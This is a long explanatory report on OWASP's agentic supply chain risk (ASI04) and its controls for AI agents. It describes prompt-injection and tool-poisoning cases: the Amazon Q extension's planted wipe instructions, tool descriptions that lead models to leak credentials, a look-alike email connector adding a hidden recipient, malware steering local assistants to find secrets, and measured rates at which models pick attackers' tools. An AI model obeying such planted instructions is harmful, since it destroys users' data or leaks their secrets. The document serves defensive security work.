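# OWASP's recommended controls for agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04)

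## What ASI04 covers and the nine controls it recommends

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance on software security, much of it as "Top 10" lists of risks. Its GenAI Security Project released the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. OWASP (2025) describes the list as a peer-reviewed framework to which more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed. The fourth entry, ASI04 or Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, covers the parts of an AI agent that its operator did not make, such as software packages, models, prompts, tools and other agents. According to the definition reproduced in Velida's *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, the vulnerability arises when third parties supply components that may be malicious, compromised or "tampered with in transit".

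A typical case from July 2025 involved Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that programmers install as an extension to Visual Studio Code. On 13 July a hacker added a prompt to the extension's public source repository, and on 17 July Amazon shipped it to users in version 1.84.0, according to Johnivan's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (2025). The prompt, which 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reproduced, contained instructions for an AI agent to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the hacker used an access token with overly broad permissions in Amazon's build system to commit code that the release process then included automatically. A syntax error kept the code from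 running. AWS revoked the token, withdrew the version and released 1.85.0.

Users who had checked that the extension came from Amazon would still have installed it. The harmful part was a few English sentences addressed to an AI agent, and a scanner built to recognise malicious code could easily miss them.

### How an agent acquires its parts

An agent is a program in which a large language model decides what to do next. It works toward a goal over several steps, using tools to act and memory to carry results forward. The model only produces text, so the software around it has to supply the tools, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has become the standard way to do that. The software connects to an MCP server, a program that runs on the same machine or somewhere on the internet, and requests a list of its tools. For each tool, the server returns a definition containing its name, a description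 and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The software places these definitions in the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers. When a tool seems to fit the task, the model writes a structured call, and the software passes it to the server and adds the result to the context.

Outside text therefore enters the loop in at least two places, the definition and the result. The model processes both alongside its user's instructions and cannot reliably distinguish documentation from commands.

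Most of a conventional software product's supply chain is fixed by the time it ships, but an agent's can change while it runs. The agent may search a registry (a catalogue of components) for a tool in the middle of a task, fetch a prompt from a remote store, or bring in another company's agent as a collaborator. A remote MCP server can also change a tool's definition after a reviewer has approved it. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) describes this as a shift from build-time artefacts to dependencies that appear while the model runs, and divides attacks on tools into those on discovery, implementation and invocation. It also notes that requests are matched to tools probabilistically, so a dependency list drawn up before deployment may differ from what the agent actually uses.

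Even an agent with a fixed set of tools has a milder form of this problem. Velida's health-data agent loads its system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, from a cloud configuration store. Anyone who edits the prompt there changes the agent's behaviour at the next restart, and the edit doesn't appear in the code history.

### How a component goes bad

A poisoned prompt template is a reusable prompt with hidden instructions. An agent that fetches its "summarise this invoice" template from a public collection might receive one with an added instruction to forward the attachment to an outside address.

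Tool poisoning puts malicious instructions in a tool's definition. Bastion's *OWASP MCP Security Guide* gives the example of a database tool whose description recommends including all environment variables and connection strings in each query "for debugging purposes". A human reviewer could miss the danger because the sentence contains no obviously malicious words, but a model that follows it exposes the passwords.

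Impersonation means passing a component off as someone else's. Its most common form is typosquatting, which uses a name that differs from the real one by a character or two. The npm package postmark-mcp instead used the real name of the email service Postmark. A compromised package is a genuine package to which attackers have added malicious code. In the s1ngularity attack of 2025, attackers exploited a flawed build workflow to publish a backdoored version of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects. OWASP's public draft, *ASI04*, reports that on installation this version looked for AI assistants on the developer's machine and prompted them to help find valuable credentials.

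A rug pull is a harmful change to a component after it has been approved. For example, a tool's description can change the day after the tool passes review, and the approval still applies unless something compares the new description with the approved one.

*Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities*, a Snyk training lesson, shows how these routes can combine. In its invented example, a developer at a finance company picks a look-alike email connector from an internal registry. The connector's description contains "mandatory configuration guidance" to copy an extra recipient on all outgoing mail. The firewall raises no alert because the agent is supposed to send email. The registry then caches the connector as approved, and the company's collections and procurement agents begin leaking email too. Disabling the connector stops the leak, but the company still has to work out which agents used it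 and which messages the attacker has.

### Where ASI04 ends and its neighbours begin

ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, covers harm done with an uncompromised tool. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker words an input so that the agent counts valid records as old and deletes them. The tool has not been altered, so it would pass a signature check. ASI04 applies when someone has corrupted or faked the component before the agent uses it.

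Some real incidents fit more than one category. The public draft of ASI04 uses Amazon Q as its first attack scenario, while the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, cites the same incident under ASI02. Both classifications are defensible because the prompt arrived through the supply chain and would have caused ordinary file tools to be used destructively. For choosing controls, knowing where the hostile text got in is more useful than knowing the incident's category.

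OWASP maintains a separate Top 10 for LLM Applications with its own supply chain entry, LLM03 in the 2025 edition and LLM04 in the edition that OWASP (2026) released on 3 August. The ASI04 draft describes the 2025 entry as mainly about static corruption, meaning training data, model weights or tokenizer files that someone altered before the model went into use. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the current LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor with tools and memory. The lists overlap considerably because ASI04 also counts models and weights among its components, so a backdoored model that an agent downloads falls under both.

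### The nine controls

Velida quotes the final wording of each control. Condensed to essentials, OWASP recommends the following.

1. Provenance, SBOMs and AIBOMs: sign manifests, prompts and tool definitions; keep machine-readable inventories of software components (SBOMs) and AI components (AIBOMs); use curated registries, which list only approved components.
2. Dependency gatekeeping: admit only what is on an allowlist, fix its version, scan for look-alike names, and reject anything unsigned or of unverified origin.
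3. Containment and reproducible builds: run sensitive agents in sandboxes that restrict network access and system calls; require builds that yield identical output from identical source.
4. Secure prompts and memory: keep prompts, orchestration scripts and memory schemas under version control, with peer review and scans for anomalies.
5. Inter-agent security: make agents prove their identity to one another with certificates, allow no open registration, and sign every message.
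6. Continuous validation and monitoring: repeat the signature, hash and inventory checks while the agent runs, and watch its behaviour and use of privileges.
7. Pinning: tie prompts, tools and configurations to a content hash, a fingerprint that changes if any byte does; roll out changes in stages and reverse them automatically if the hash or the behaviour drifts.
8. Kill switch: prepare a way to disable a tool, prompt or agent connection across all deployments at once.
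9. Zero-trust design: build the system on the assumption that the model or any agent component may fail or fall to an attacker.

The controls range from specific mechanisms, such as a kill switch that an auditor can test, to broad principles, such as zero-trust design, which has no obvious pass mark. In one agent, Velida counts five of the nine as fully in place and four as partial. The gaps include generating the inventories, checking prompts and tools against their hashes at runtime, and switching off a single tool. The agent was an easy case because its twelve tools were compiled into the program. Velida considers the missing controls critical for anyone who loads tools dynamically or uses MCP servers.

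### What changed from the draft

OWASP's repository holds two versions of the public draft. Both divide the measures into classical supply chain security, such as signing, SBOMs and allowlists, and practices specific to agents, such as reviewing prompts and authenticating other agents. The reasoning was that an organisation should have the traditional measures in place before adding new ones. The final text drops this division, adds the kill switch and the zero-trust principle, and extends pinning from packages to everything that shapes behaviour. Both drafts also include red-team exercises, in which testers plant a malicious plugin or a poisoned template to test the defences. These are not among the final nine controls, though Sotiropoulos still recommends them for the Top 10 as a whole.

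One version of the draft also recommended privilege scoping, which restricts what each agent identity may do so that it cannot install tools without authorisation or inherit broad access. In the final nine controls, privilege appears only as something to monitor. OWASP deals with the subject mainly in ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* summarises the ASI03 mitigations as short-lived credentials, permissions scoped to the task, authorisation of every action and a separate identity for each agent. A team that uses ASI04 as a self-contained checklist will miss these mitigations, which it should also apply. The Amazon Q intruder got in through an over-permissioned token that belonged to a build service rather than an agent, but the remedy in both cases is to restrict permissions.

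### The related OWASP documents

OWASP documents come from different projects and differ in maturity. The GenAI Security Project, which wrote the agentic Top 10, also wrote two guides to MCP. One of them, *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (November 2025), is for organisations that connect to servers they did not write. It covers server discovery, client sandboxing, authentication and authorisation, governance workflows, least-privilege access and human approval.

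*A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development* (February 2026) is for people who build MCP servers. It supplies much of the credential detail that ASI04 lacks: access tokens should last minutes rather than hours, servers should never forward a client's token to another service, and secrets should stay where the model cannot read them. Bastion, a compliance vendor that summarises the guide's eight domains, calls the guide's recommendation of signed tool manifests aspirational because the MCP specification has no signing mechanism. Bastion also faults the guide for including little about third-party servers, though the November guide is about those.

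The same project announced an Agent Control Standard in September 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Its *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, which was on the project's site by November 2026, covers supply chain security as well as architecture, identity and runtime protection.

The MCP Top 10 is a separate OWASP project, still in beta. It covers tool poisoning and dependency tampering, but also "shadow" MCP servers, which developers set up for experiments without approval from security, often with default credentials. ASI04's controls do little for a server that is missing from the inventory. The Agentic Skills Top 10, another separate project, was labeled version 1.0 on its page by March 2026, and *Top 10 Agentic Skills Risks from OWASP* (Ankerholz, 2026) presented the list to system administrators that August. Skills are reusable packages of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads for a kind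 of task. OWASP (2026) distinguishes them from MCP tools, which determine the available actions, while skills determine how the agent combines them. Attackers had already planted malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace by then. The list has separate entries for update drift and poor scanning, and recommends hash verification for the first and combining several scanners for the second.

### How much weight the guidance can bear

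Following ASI04 is voluntary. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* points out that neither Top 10 is a compliance framework, although organisations can map both to frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 or to their duties under the EU AI Act. ASI04's authority comes from the people who wrote and reviewed it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a review board with members from the US standards agency NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, and say that recorded incidents shaped the entries. This is good evidence that the attacks are real and that experienced defenders find the controls sensible, but OWASP gives no measurement of how much risk any of the nine controls removes.

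The 2026 LLM list combines an expert vote, which counts for three-quarters of the ranking, with data on 7,714 recorded incidents, which counts for the rest. Invicti reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten by incident count alone. The list's editors kept it first partly because they attribute the low count to good defences. If they are right, raw incident counts are a poor guide to which controls work, since a successful control reduces the number of incidents, and controlled tests would be more informative. Poireault (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reported that OWASP formed an Agentic Research Council in June 2026 to connect academic work with operational practice.

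The nine controls cover three stages of work, though OWASP does not list them in that order and several combine measures from different stages. A team first decides which components to approve, using inventories, curated registries, allowlists and scans. It then verifies that what arrived is what it approved and fixes it to that version, using signatures, provenance records, reproducible builds and pins. Finally, it contains the component at runtime with sandboxes, narrow credentials, monitoring and a kill switch. The order matters because a team cannot check the signature of a component it does not know it has, and pinning a component that was malicious from the start only keeps the malicious version in place. Containment is for cases like Amazon Q 1.84.0, where the harmful version came through the vendor's own release process.

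## Deciding which components to admit: inventories, registries, allowlists and scanning

### Listing what is in use

A new admission rule doesn't cover components already in use, such as an MCP server that a developer connected last month, so the first step is to list them. ASI04 recommends keeping this list as an SBOM and an AIBOM. Velida puts model versions, prompt templates, tool registrations, embedding models (which turn text into numbers for searching) and guardrail settings in the AIBOM. If an agent uses MCP, the inventory also needs an entry for each server and its tool definitions, with supplier, version and hash. For skills, OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) adds the installation date, the person who installed the skill and the result of the last scan.

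An entry for one MCP server could look like this (the server and its supplier are invented):

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Component | ledger-mail, an MCP server that runs locally |
| Supplier | Example Mail Ltd |
| Version and source | 2.4.1, from the internal registry |
| Package hash | SHA-256, 3f9a… |
| Tools | send_invoice, find_contact |
| Hash of tool definitions | SHA-256, b71c… |
| Access | Invoice mailbox; the supplier's mail service |
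| Used by | Collections agent, procurement agent |
| Owner | Finance platform team |
| Decision | Approved 12 October 2026; next review in January 2027 |

The package hash identifies the code, and the hash of the tool definitions identifies the text that the model reads. A remote server provides no package to hash, so the team can record only the tool definitions, which may stay the same while the code behind them changes.

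CycloneDX, an OWASP standard, is a common format for component inventories. It describes components, services and the dependencies between them in JSON or XML, and since 2023 it has had a component type for machine-learning models. A local MCP server can be listed as a component and a remote one as a service. The format's free-form properties can hold the server's internal owner and the hash of its tool definitions.

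OWASP's own tool, the AIBOM Generator, covers only part of this. OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) describes it as an open-source program that its makers gave to the GenAI Security Project. It extracts a model's published metadata from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and writes a CycloneDX file. OWASP says the tool also shows a checklist of fields and a completeness score.

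Most components that belong in an ASI04 inventory, including a company's prompts, MCP servers, tool definitions and partner agents, are not on Hugging Face. If the company's agent calls a commercial model through an API, the generator may have nothing to describe. The ai-bom scanner on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, instead searches the company's own source code, dependency files and configuration files for AI components. With more access, it also examines containers. A team will probably need both kinds of tool, and will still have to export its prompts and request the tool list from each MCP server.

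A completeness score also measures only how many fields are filled in, so an entry that names the wrong supplier can still get full marks. To test accuracy, a team has to compare the entry with the component itself, for example by recomputing a hash. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint about model cards, datasheets and SBOMs, which document origins but rarely contain verifiable, machine-readable evidence of a model's security.

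Official support for AIBOMs is growing. In 2023, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that SBOMs should include AI models and their data, and in 2026 the G7's cybersecurity agencies published guidelines, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). AIBOM tools are less advanced than SBOM tools. VentureBeat's *Seven steps to AI supply chain visibility* reports that programs such as Syft and Trivy list ordinary software in minutes, while organisations starting on AI inventories may have to fill gaps by hand. Neither source establishes how many organisations keep an AIBOM or how many entries are correct.

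An inventory does not block anything, including, as VentureBeat points out, a poisoned model or prompt injection. Ngo, a Microsoft employee writing for the industry group SAFECode, says inventories are most routinely used for risk management and incident response. If ledger-mail 2.4.1 turns out to be malicious, a search of the inventory immediately finds both affected agents. The finance company in Snyk's training lesson had to work out which agents were affected after the leak.

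### Restricting where components come from

In an open registry, anyone with an account can publish. ClawHub, a marketplace for skills, required only a skill file and a week-old GitHub account to publish, according to OWASP, and it had no automated scanning when a large malware campaign reached it in January 2026. Popularity was a poor guide to safety, since five of the seven most-downloaded skills were malware at the campaign's peak.

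A namespace-verified registry requires publishers to prove that they control the name they publish under. The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, works this way. A publisher either logs in through GitHub and gets a prefix that matches the account, or proves control of a domain and uses that as the prefix. The registry stores only a description of each server and a pointer to its package on npm or a similar site. It checks that the package refers back to the same registry entry, but does not scan the code. Under these rules, postmark-mcp's publisher could not have used Postmark's domain, but could have published the same code under a personal account, and users who ignored the prefix could still have installed it.

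Curated registries go further, and OWASP recommends that companies run one for skills by hosting approved skills on an internal mirror. This is the strongest control of the three, but it depends on the quality of the review, and the look-alike connector in Snyk's lesson came from an internal registry. Companies can't leave that review to the public ecosystem. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) maps existing MCP defences to the part of the system that has to enforce them, and shows that most protect individual tools while the registry and supply chain layer remains thinly defended.

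### How common malicious skills are

In the first audit of ClawHub, the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%. OWASP later put the campaign's total at 1,184 skills from 12 publisher accounts, but gives no marketplace total from which to calculate a rate. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%.

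The teams drew their samples from different sources. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which index public GitHub repositories, but not from ClawHub. ClawHub was then a small marketplace, so a few accounts could greatly raise its rate by uploading in bulk. Large campaigns also distort Liu and colleagues' sample, since one actor was behind 54.1% of the 157.

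Liu and colleagues also set a high standard of proof. They first used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills. They then ran each one in an isolated container with fake credentials and a 60-second limit, and 762 behaved suspiciously. They counted a skill as malicious only when two reviewers agreed. An audit that looks for a known campaign can instead count every skill that contacts the campaign's server, without waiting for an attack to run.

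Their count of 157 is therefore a minimum. They rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold, which suggests about 80 missed attacks among the 4,130. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the test, and the study does not establish how many of those were malicious.

In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) later scanned 30,228 ClawHub skills and confirmed 48 as malicious, again 0.16%. Removals and the marketplace's growth may explain much of the fall from 12%. The 0.16% is also a lower bound, because they reviewed only the 101 skills that their detector flagged at a strict threshold. All these rates are shares of skills, not of downloads. The chance that a given download is malicious can be much higher when attackers imitate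 the skills people search for most.

### Why an allowlist must name the provider

An allowlist turns these choices into a rule that software can enforce, but it works only if each entry identifies a single component. MCP requires tool names to be unique only within a server, so two servers may offer tools with the same name. If an entry contains only "send_invoice", both tools pass and the model chooses between them.

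Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, measured how often the model chooses wrongly, a failure they call provider misbinding. They connected five models to a legitimate server with a tool for fetching datasets and to an attacker's server with one competing tool. They varied the competing tool's name, description and input schema, and ran 50 trials per model for each of twelve combinations. The table shows the share of trials in which the model picked the attacker's tool in four of these combinations.

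| Attacker's tool | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Same name and description, incompatible schema | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name and description, compatible schema | 6% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Different name, description claiming official approval, compatible schema | 0% | 50% | 42% | 4% | 20% |

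A shared name alone rarely misled the models. A full copy almost always misled three of them, even though half the prompts stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. Claude Sonnet 5 was misled in 6% of the trials with a full copy and asked the user to clarify in the other 94%, which helps only if the user can tell two identically named tools apart. The last row shows that a ban on duplicate names would not stop some attacks.

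The percentages come from a single task and may differ elsewhere, but the remedy doesn't depend on them. An allowlist entry should name both the server and the tool, and the software around the model should block any call that doesn't match both. The attack requires a connection to the attacker's server, so an allowlist of verified servers stops it earlier than a list of tools can.

### Admitting other agents

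ASI04 applies the same caution to agents that work together. The control that Velida quotes forbids open registration, so an agent cannot add itself to the directory where other agents look for collaborators. Someone has to approve it first and issue it a certificate.

The agents then use these certificates in mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, usually only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, both sides present a certificate, and each checks that the other holds the matching private key and that a trusted authority issued the certificate. A stranger therefore can't pose as the company's procurement agent. But if someone poisons the real procurement agent's prompt, its certificate remains valid and its harmful requests pass the check, so other controls have to catch them.

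A directory of agents also needs a named approver and a quick way to withdraw a certificate. In comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) attributes many risks in agent identity to poor governance rather than weak cryptography, and lists improvised allowlists, unsigned metadata, manual key registration and weak ways to revoke access. Velida's application is not a test of this control, because it contains only one agent and uses tokens and keys to call other services.

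### Examining each candidate

Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, could in principle filter out poisoned tool definitions, but Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, found that none of those they tested does so deliberately. They compared eleven frameworks, including LangChain, CrewAI, LlamaIndex and Google ADK, with the plain OpenAI API as a twelfth configuration. They combined each with 18 models from nine providers and 45 attack scenarios, for 9,720 combinations. The agent received a harmless request while connected to a legitimate server and a malicious one, with a planted secret it could access. An attack counted as successful if the agent issued a call aimed at the attacker's address or the planted secret, or if the attacker's server received a request.

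Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that gave a result. In 12.1% of those successes, the secret verifiably reached the attacker's server. Nine of the twelve configurations had success rates between 23% and 26%. Pydantic AI's rate was lower, at 16.6%, because it refuses duplicate tool names, which blocked 14 scenarios before they reached the model. Success rates varied far more by model, from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. A team should therefore test the model as carefully as the tools it admits. Some models may have done well because their training data included similar published attacks, so new attacks could narrow the gap between models.

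Since the frameworks don't filter, the team has to scan candidates itself. A pattern-based scanner searches for known warning signs, such as code that downloads and runs a file or a description that contains orders for the model. It is fast and gives the same answer every time, but an attacker can reword an instruction until no pattern matches. A model-based scanner uses a language model to judge the text's purpose. It handles new wording better, but the model can misjudge. A behavioural scanner runs the component in a sandbox with fake credentials and records what it does. This gives the most direct evidence of harm, but only for behaviour that occurs during the test.

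Shaikh and Montaruli built a pattern-based scanner that checks tool definitions for instructions, encoded content and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless definitions (7.2%). Every detection came from the instruction patterns, and the other two checks added only false alarms. Most false alarms came from definitions that legitimately mentioned a neighbouring tool. The attacks it missed either put their instructions outside the description or phrased them in ways the patterns didn't cover.

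Etteib and colleagues built Locate-and-Judge, a detector for attacks in skills. A small model reads a skill for instructions and picks out the passages that draw most of its attention, and a larger model judges only those passages. They tested it on skills they had inserted attacks into, and then on real marketplace skills alongside two existing scanners, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Cisco's Skill Scanner.

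| Scanner and test set | Malicious items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern checks, tool definitions | 20 of 45 | 9 of 125 |
| Strict patterns, laboratory skills | 4 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| Language model on every passage, laboratory skills | 10 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| Locate-and-Judge, laboratory skills | 11 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| SkillSpector, marketplace skills | 13 of 65 | 1 of 13 |
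| Cisco Skill Scanner, marketplace skills | 10 of 65 | 0 of 13 |
| Locate-and-Judge, marketplace skills | 62 of 65 | 7 of 13 |

The laboratory results are the fairer comparison, although they cover only 21 attacks. The marketplace sample consists of skills that the researchers' own detectors had flagged, which inflates Locate-and-Judge's 62 of 65 and leaves out attacks that those detectors missed. It also overstates the false-alarm rate because it contains few ordinary skills. The other two scanners' low scores still matter, because reviewers confirmed that the skills those scanners missed were malicious. OWASP recommends SkillSpector as an example of a scanner designed for skills and describes its optional language-model stage. Etteib and colleagues classify it as a keyword scanner, so their result may not reflect its performance with that stage switched on.

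Behavioural testing gave far fewer false alarms. Liu and colleagues combined static checks with sandbox runs and achieved 99.6% precision on 300 labelled skills, so almost everything they flagged was malicious. The best purely static method they compared reached at most 1.1% precision on their candidates.

When attacks are rare, most of a scanner's alarms are false. If 16 of 10,000 candidates are malicious, as in the marketplace studies, a scanner that performs like the pattern checks on tool definitions would catch about 7 of them and flag about 720 harmless candidates. A marketplace would struggle to review that many by hand. The 125 harmless definitions that Shaikh and Montaruli used came from only ten servers, so at the same rate a company that considers 50 similar servers a year would have about 45 false alarms. It could review those by hand, which is a reasonable amount of work for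 catching some of the crudest attacks.

Price is no longer a serious obstacle to model-based scanning. Etteib and colleagues estimate that the larger model's share of scanning all 134,934 skills in their study cost $34, or $76 if it read every skill in full. OWASP recommends combining pattern, model-based and behavioural scanners and repeating the scans as they improve. It also warns against relying on a scanner that is itself a skill, because some scanner skills on ClawHub were malicious. A clean result from all three types of scanner lowers the risk, but no one has measured by how much, and a person should still read the instructions and tool definitions of any component that will handle credentials or money.

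### Recording the decision and its owner

Someone in the company has to take responsibility for each decision, because suppliers often decline to. Shaikh and Montaruli reported five weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. The maintainers of the MCP software kit said responsibility lay with the applications that use it, LangChain said that passing definitions on unchanged was intended, and Microsoft replied that its documentation treats MCP servers as trusted.

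OWASP recommends an approval workflow for every skill, as for other software, and a revocation process tied to staff departures. Otherwise a skill can stay active with the credentials of a developer who has left. The same kind of approval record works for skills, MCP servers, prompts and models. It should name the person who approved the component and the person now responsible for it, and list the access granted, the scans run, any warnings accepted and the next review date. Teams should record rejections too, so that another team doesn't later admit the same component.

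An approval covers only the version the reviewer examined, so the record needs to include that version's hashes. Signatures and pinning can later tie those hashes to what the agent loads.

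## Verifying components and fixing their versions: signatures, provenance and pinning

### How signing works

The hash in an approval record lets a team confirm that the file it installs is the one it reviewed. Every new release has a new hash, so the team also needs a way to tell whether the release came from the supplier. Signing provides this in five steps:

1. The publisher computes the artefact's hash.
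2. The publisher signs the hash with a private key that nobody else should hold.
3. The publisher releases the signature alongside the artefact.
4. The user recomputes the hash from the downloaded file and checks the signature against it with the matching public key.
5. The user checks that the key belongs to the expected publisher.

Anyone can create a key and sign a malicious package with it, so an impostor's package passes the check in step 4, and only step 5 exposes the impostor.

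A thief who obtains a long-lived private key can sign anything in the publisher's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this by using keys that exist for minutes. Red Hat's *Who really built that* (2026) applies it to agent cards, the documents that describe agents to one another. The build system proves its identity with a token it already has, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a new key to that build workflow. The workflow signs the card and discards the key, while the signature and certificate go into a public, append-only log. Software that receives the card checks the signature and log entry, and checks that the certificate names the expected repository and workflow.

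Red Hat's implementation has an audit mode, which reports failures without blocking anything. Even with blocking switched on, it accepts unsigned cards so that older ones keep working. An attacker who can replace a card could therefore bypass the check by omitting the signature. ASI04 recommends rejecting unsigned components, so a team should stop accepting unsigned cards once it has signed its own.

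The identity check can also be too strict. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested a rule that raises an alert whenever any part of the signing identity changes. It flagged 75.8% of packages with at least two Sigstore-style signatures, largely because the identity includes the Git branch or tag and many projects sign each release from a new tag. Ignoring branches and tags cut the share to 13.9%. A workable rule requires the same repository and workflow file but accepts any tag.

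### Which parts of an agent can carry a signature

A publisher can sign any file, including packages, model weights, prompts, skills and agent cards. Tool definitions are harder to sign because the server sends them during a live exchange. None of the changes that Model Context Protocol (2026) lists for the July 2026 revision adds a way to sign them. Servers should now identify themselves in each result, but a malicious server can give any name.

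Several proposals would fill the gap. In *ETDI* (2025), the provider signs the tool's complete definition, including its version and required permissions, and the client flags any definition whose signature is missing or invalid. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, also has the client store the hash of each approved definition. Both designs detect changes made to a definition after signing, but, as Sharif acknowledges, they don't stop a provider from signing its own poisoned definition. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) showed that validly signed and pinned tools could still leak data.

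*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) tested signed manifests on a larger scale, but the company that runs the agent signs these manifests, and each one describes a single tool call, listing the tool, the access requested and the time. The tests used batches of up to 50,000 synthetic manifests, some of them expired, replayed, malformed or unauthorised. The system rejected more than 98.7% of the invalid manifests, and verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds.

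The speed suggests that signing is fast enough to use on every call. The rejection rate is less reassuring, since software that checks timestamps and signatures should reject every call where either is invalid. The paper's configuration table still has placeholders for the signature scheme and the number of runs, which makes the result hard to reproduce. The test did not include poisoned tool definitions, so it is not evidence for ETDI or MCPS.

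### What provenance adds

A provenance attestation records the source repository and commit an artefact was built from, the build workflow, and the platform that ran it. A user can then reject a package that has the right name but was built from the wrong repository.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how far a user can trust provenance records. Build Level 2 requires a hosted build platform and authenticated provenance, so an impostor can't produce an attestation that points to the real project's repository. Build Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't plant false entries in another's cache, access the platform's signing key or other secrets, or influence a later build's environment.

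Many packages have no provenance. Santos-Grueiro found provenance on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, in samples limited to packages with regular releases. A team that followed ASI04 strictly and rejected everything of unverified origin would be unable to use about half of the popular packages.

The package manager pnpm offers a milder rule, which refuses a release only if its evidence is weaker than that of an earlier release. Santos-Grueiro replayed this rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 incidents in which attackers had stolen a maintainer's credentials. The rule flagged 17, but the attackers could have got 15 of those past it by adding evidence of their own. It also blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages. In 14 of those cases the cause was semver 6.3.1, a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

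### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, according to Centraleyes' *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted Code*. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the names of the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath.

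The attackers used TanStack's own release pipeline. According to the SLSA project, code from an outside contribution ran with trusted permissions and altered a cache that the release workflow later loaded. The attackers' code then took the workflow's identity token and published the packages. The packages' attestations were valid and correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch.

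Several reports said that the packages carried valid Level 3 attestations. The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but that npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. TanStack's build platform lacked the isolation that Level 3 requires, which would have blocked the cache poisoning. The project also says that a user at Level 2 trusts every developer who can influence the build, while a user at Level 3 trusts the platform. On GitHub, projects currently reach Level 3 by using a shared build workflow that individual developers don't write, so users have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

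According to the reply, Level 3 would not have removed the misconfiguration that let outside code run, because SLSA does not assess whether a workflow's triggers are safe. Attackers can use the same weakness to steal publishing credentials. The table shows how different checks would have turned out.

| Check | Malicious TanStack versions |
|---|---|
| The signature is valid | Pass |
| The attestation names the expected builder | Pass |
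| It names the expected repository, workflow and branch | Pass |
| The evidence is as strong as for earlier releases | Pass |
| The build platform meets Level 3 | Fail |
| The workflow run that published the package succeeded | Fail |
| An independent rebuild gives an identical package | Fail, if the build is reproducible |

The failed workflow runs were the quickest sign of the attack. Both runs that published malicious packages failed because a test step caught a problem, but the packages were already on npm by then. Standard SLSA tools don't check whether a run failed. The SLSA project estimates that an alert on packages published from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes. A more careful attacker could let the run finish successfully, so the alert is useful but can't replace isolation.

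Reproducible builds, which ASI04 recommends for sensitive agents, let an independent party rebuild a package on its own machines and compare hashes. The poisoned TanStack cache would not have been on those machines, so the hashes would have differed. A rebuild of Amazon Q would have matched, because the malicious prompt was in the source repository. Evidence that someone had reviewed the commit would have been more useful there, and SLSA 1.2 defines a way to record it.

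Attackers have also released malicious packages through other projects' trusted publishers, the build workflows those projects had registered with npm. Santos-Grueiro found 119 such malicious versions, across 46 packages, in npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026. The pnpm rule flagged none of them.

### What each kind of pin leaves free to change

Verification helps a team judge a new version of a component, and pinning keeps that version out until the team has judged it. For example, if an MCP client starts a local server with a command that names a package but no version, a restart can accidentally load a release that nobody has reviewed.

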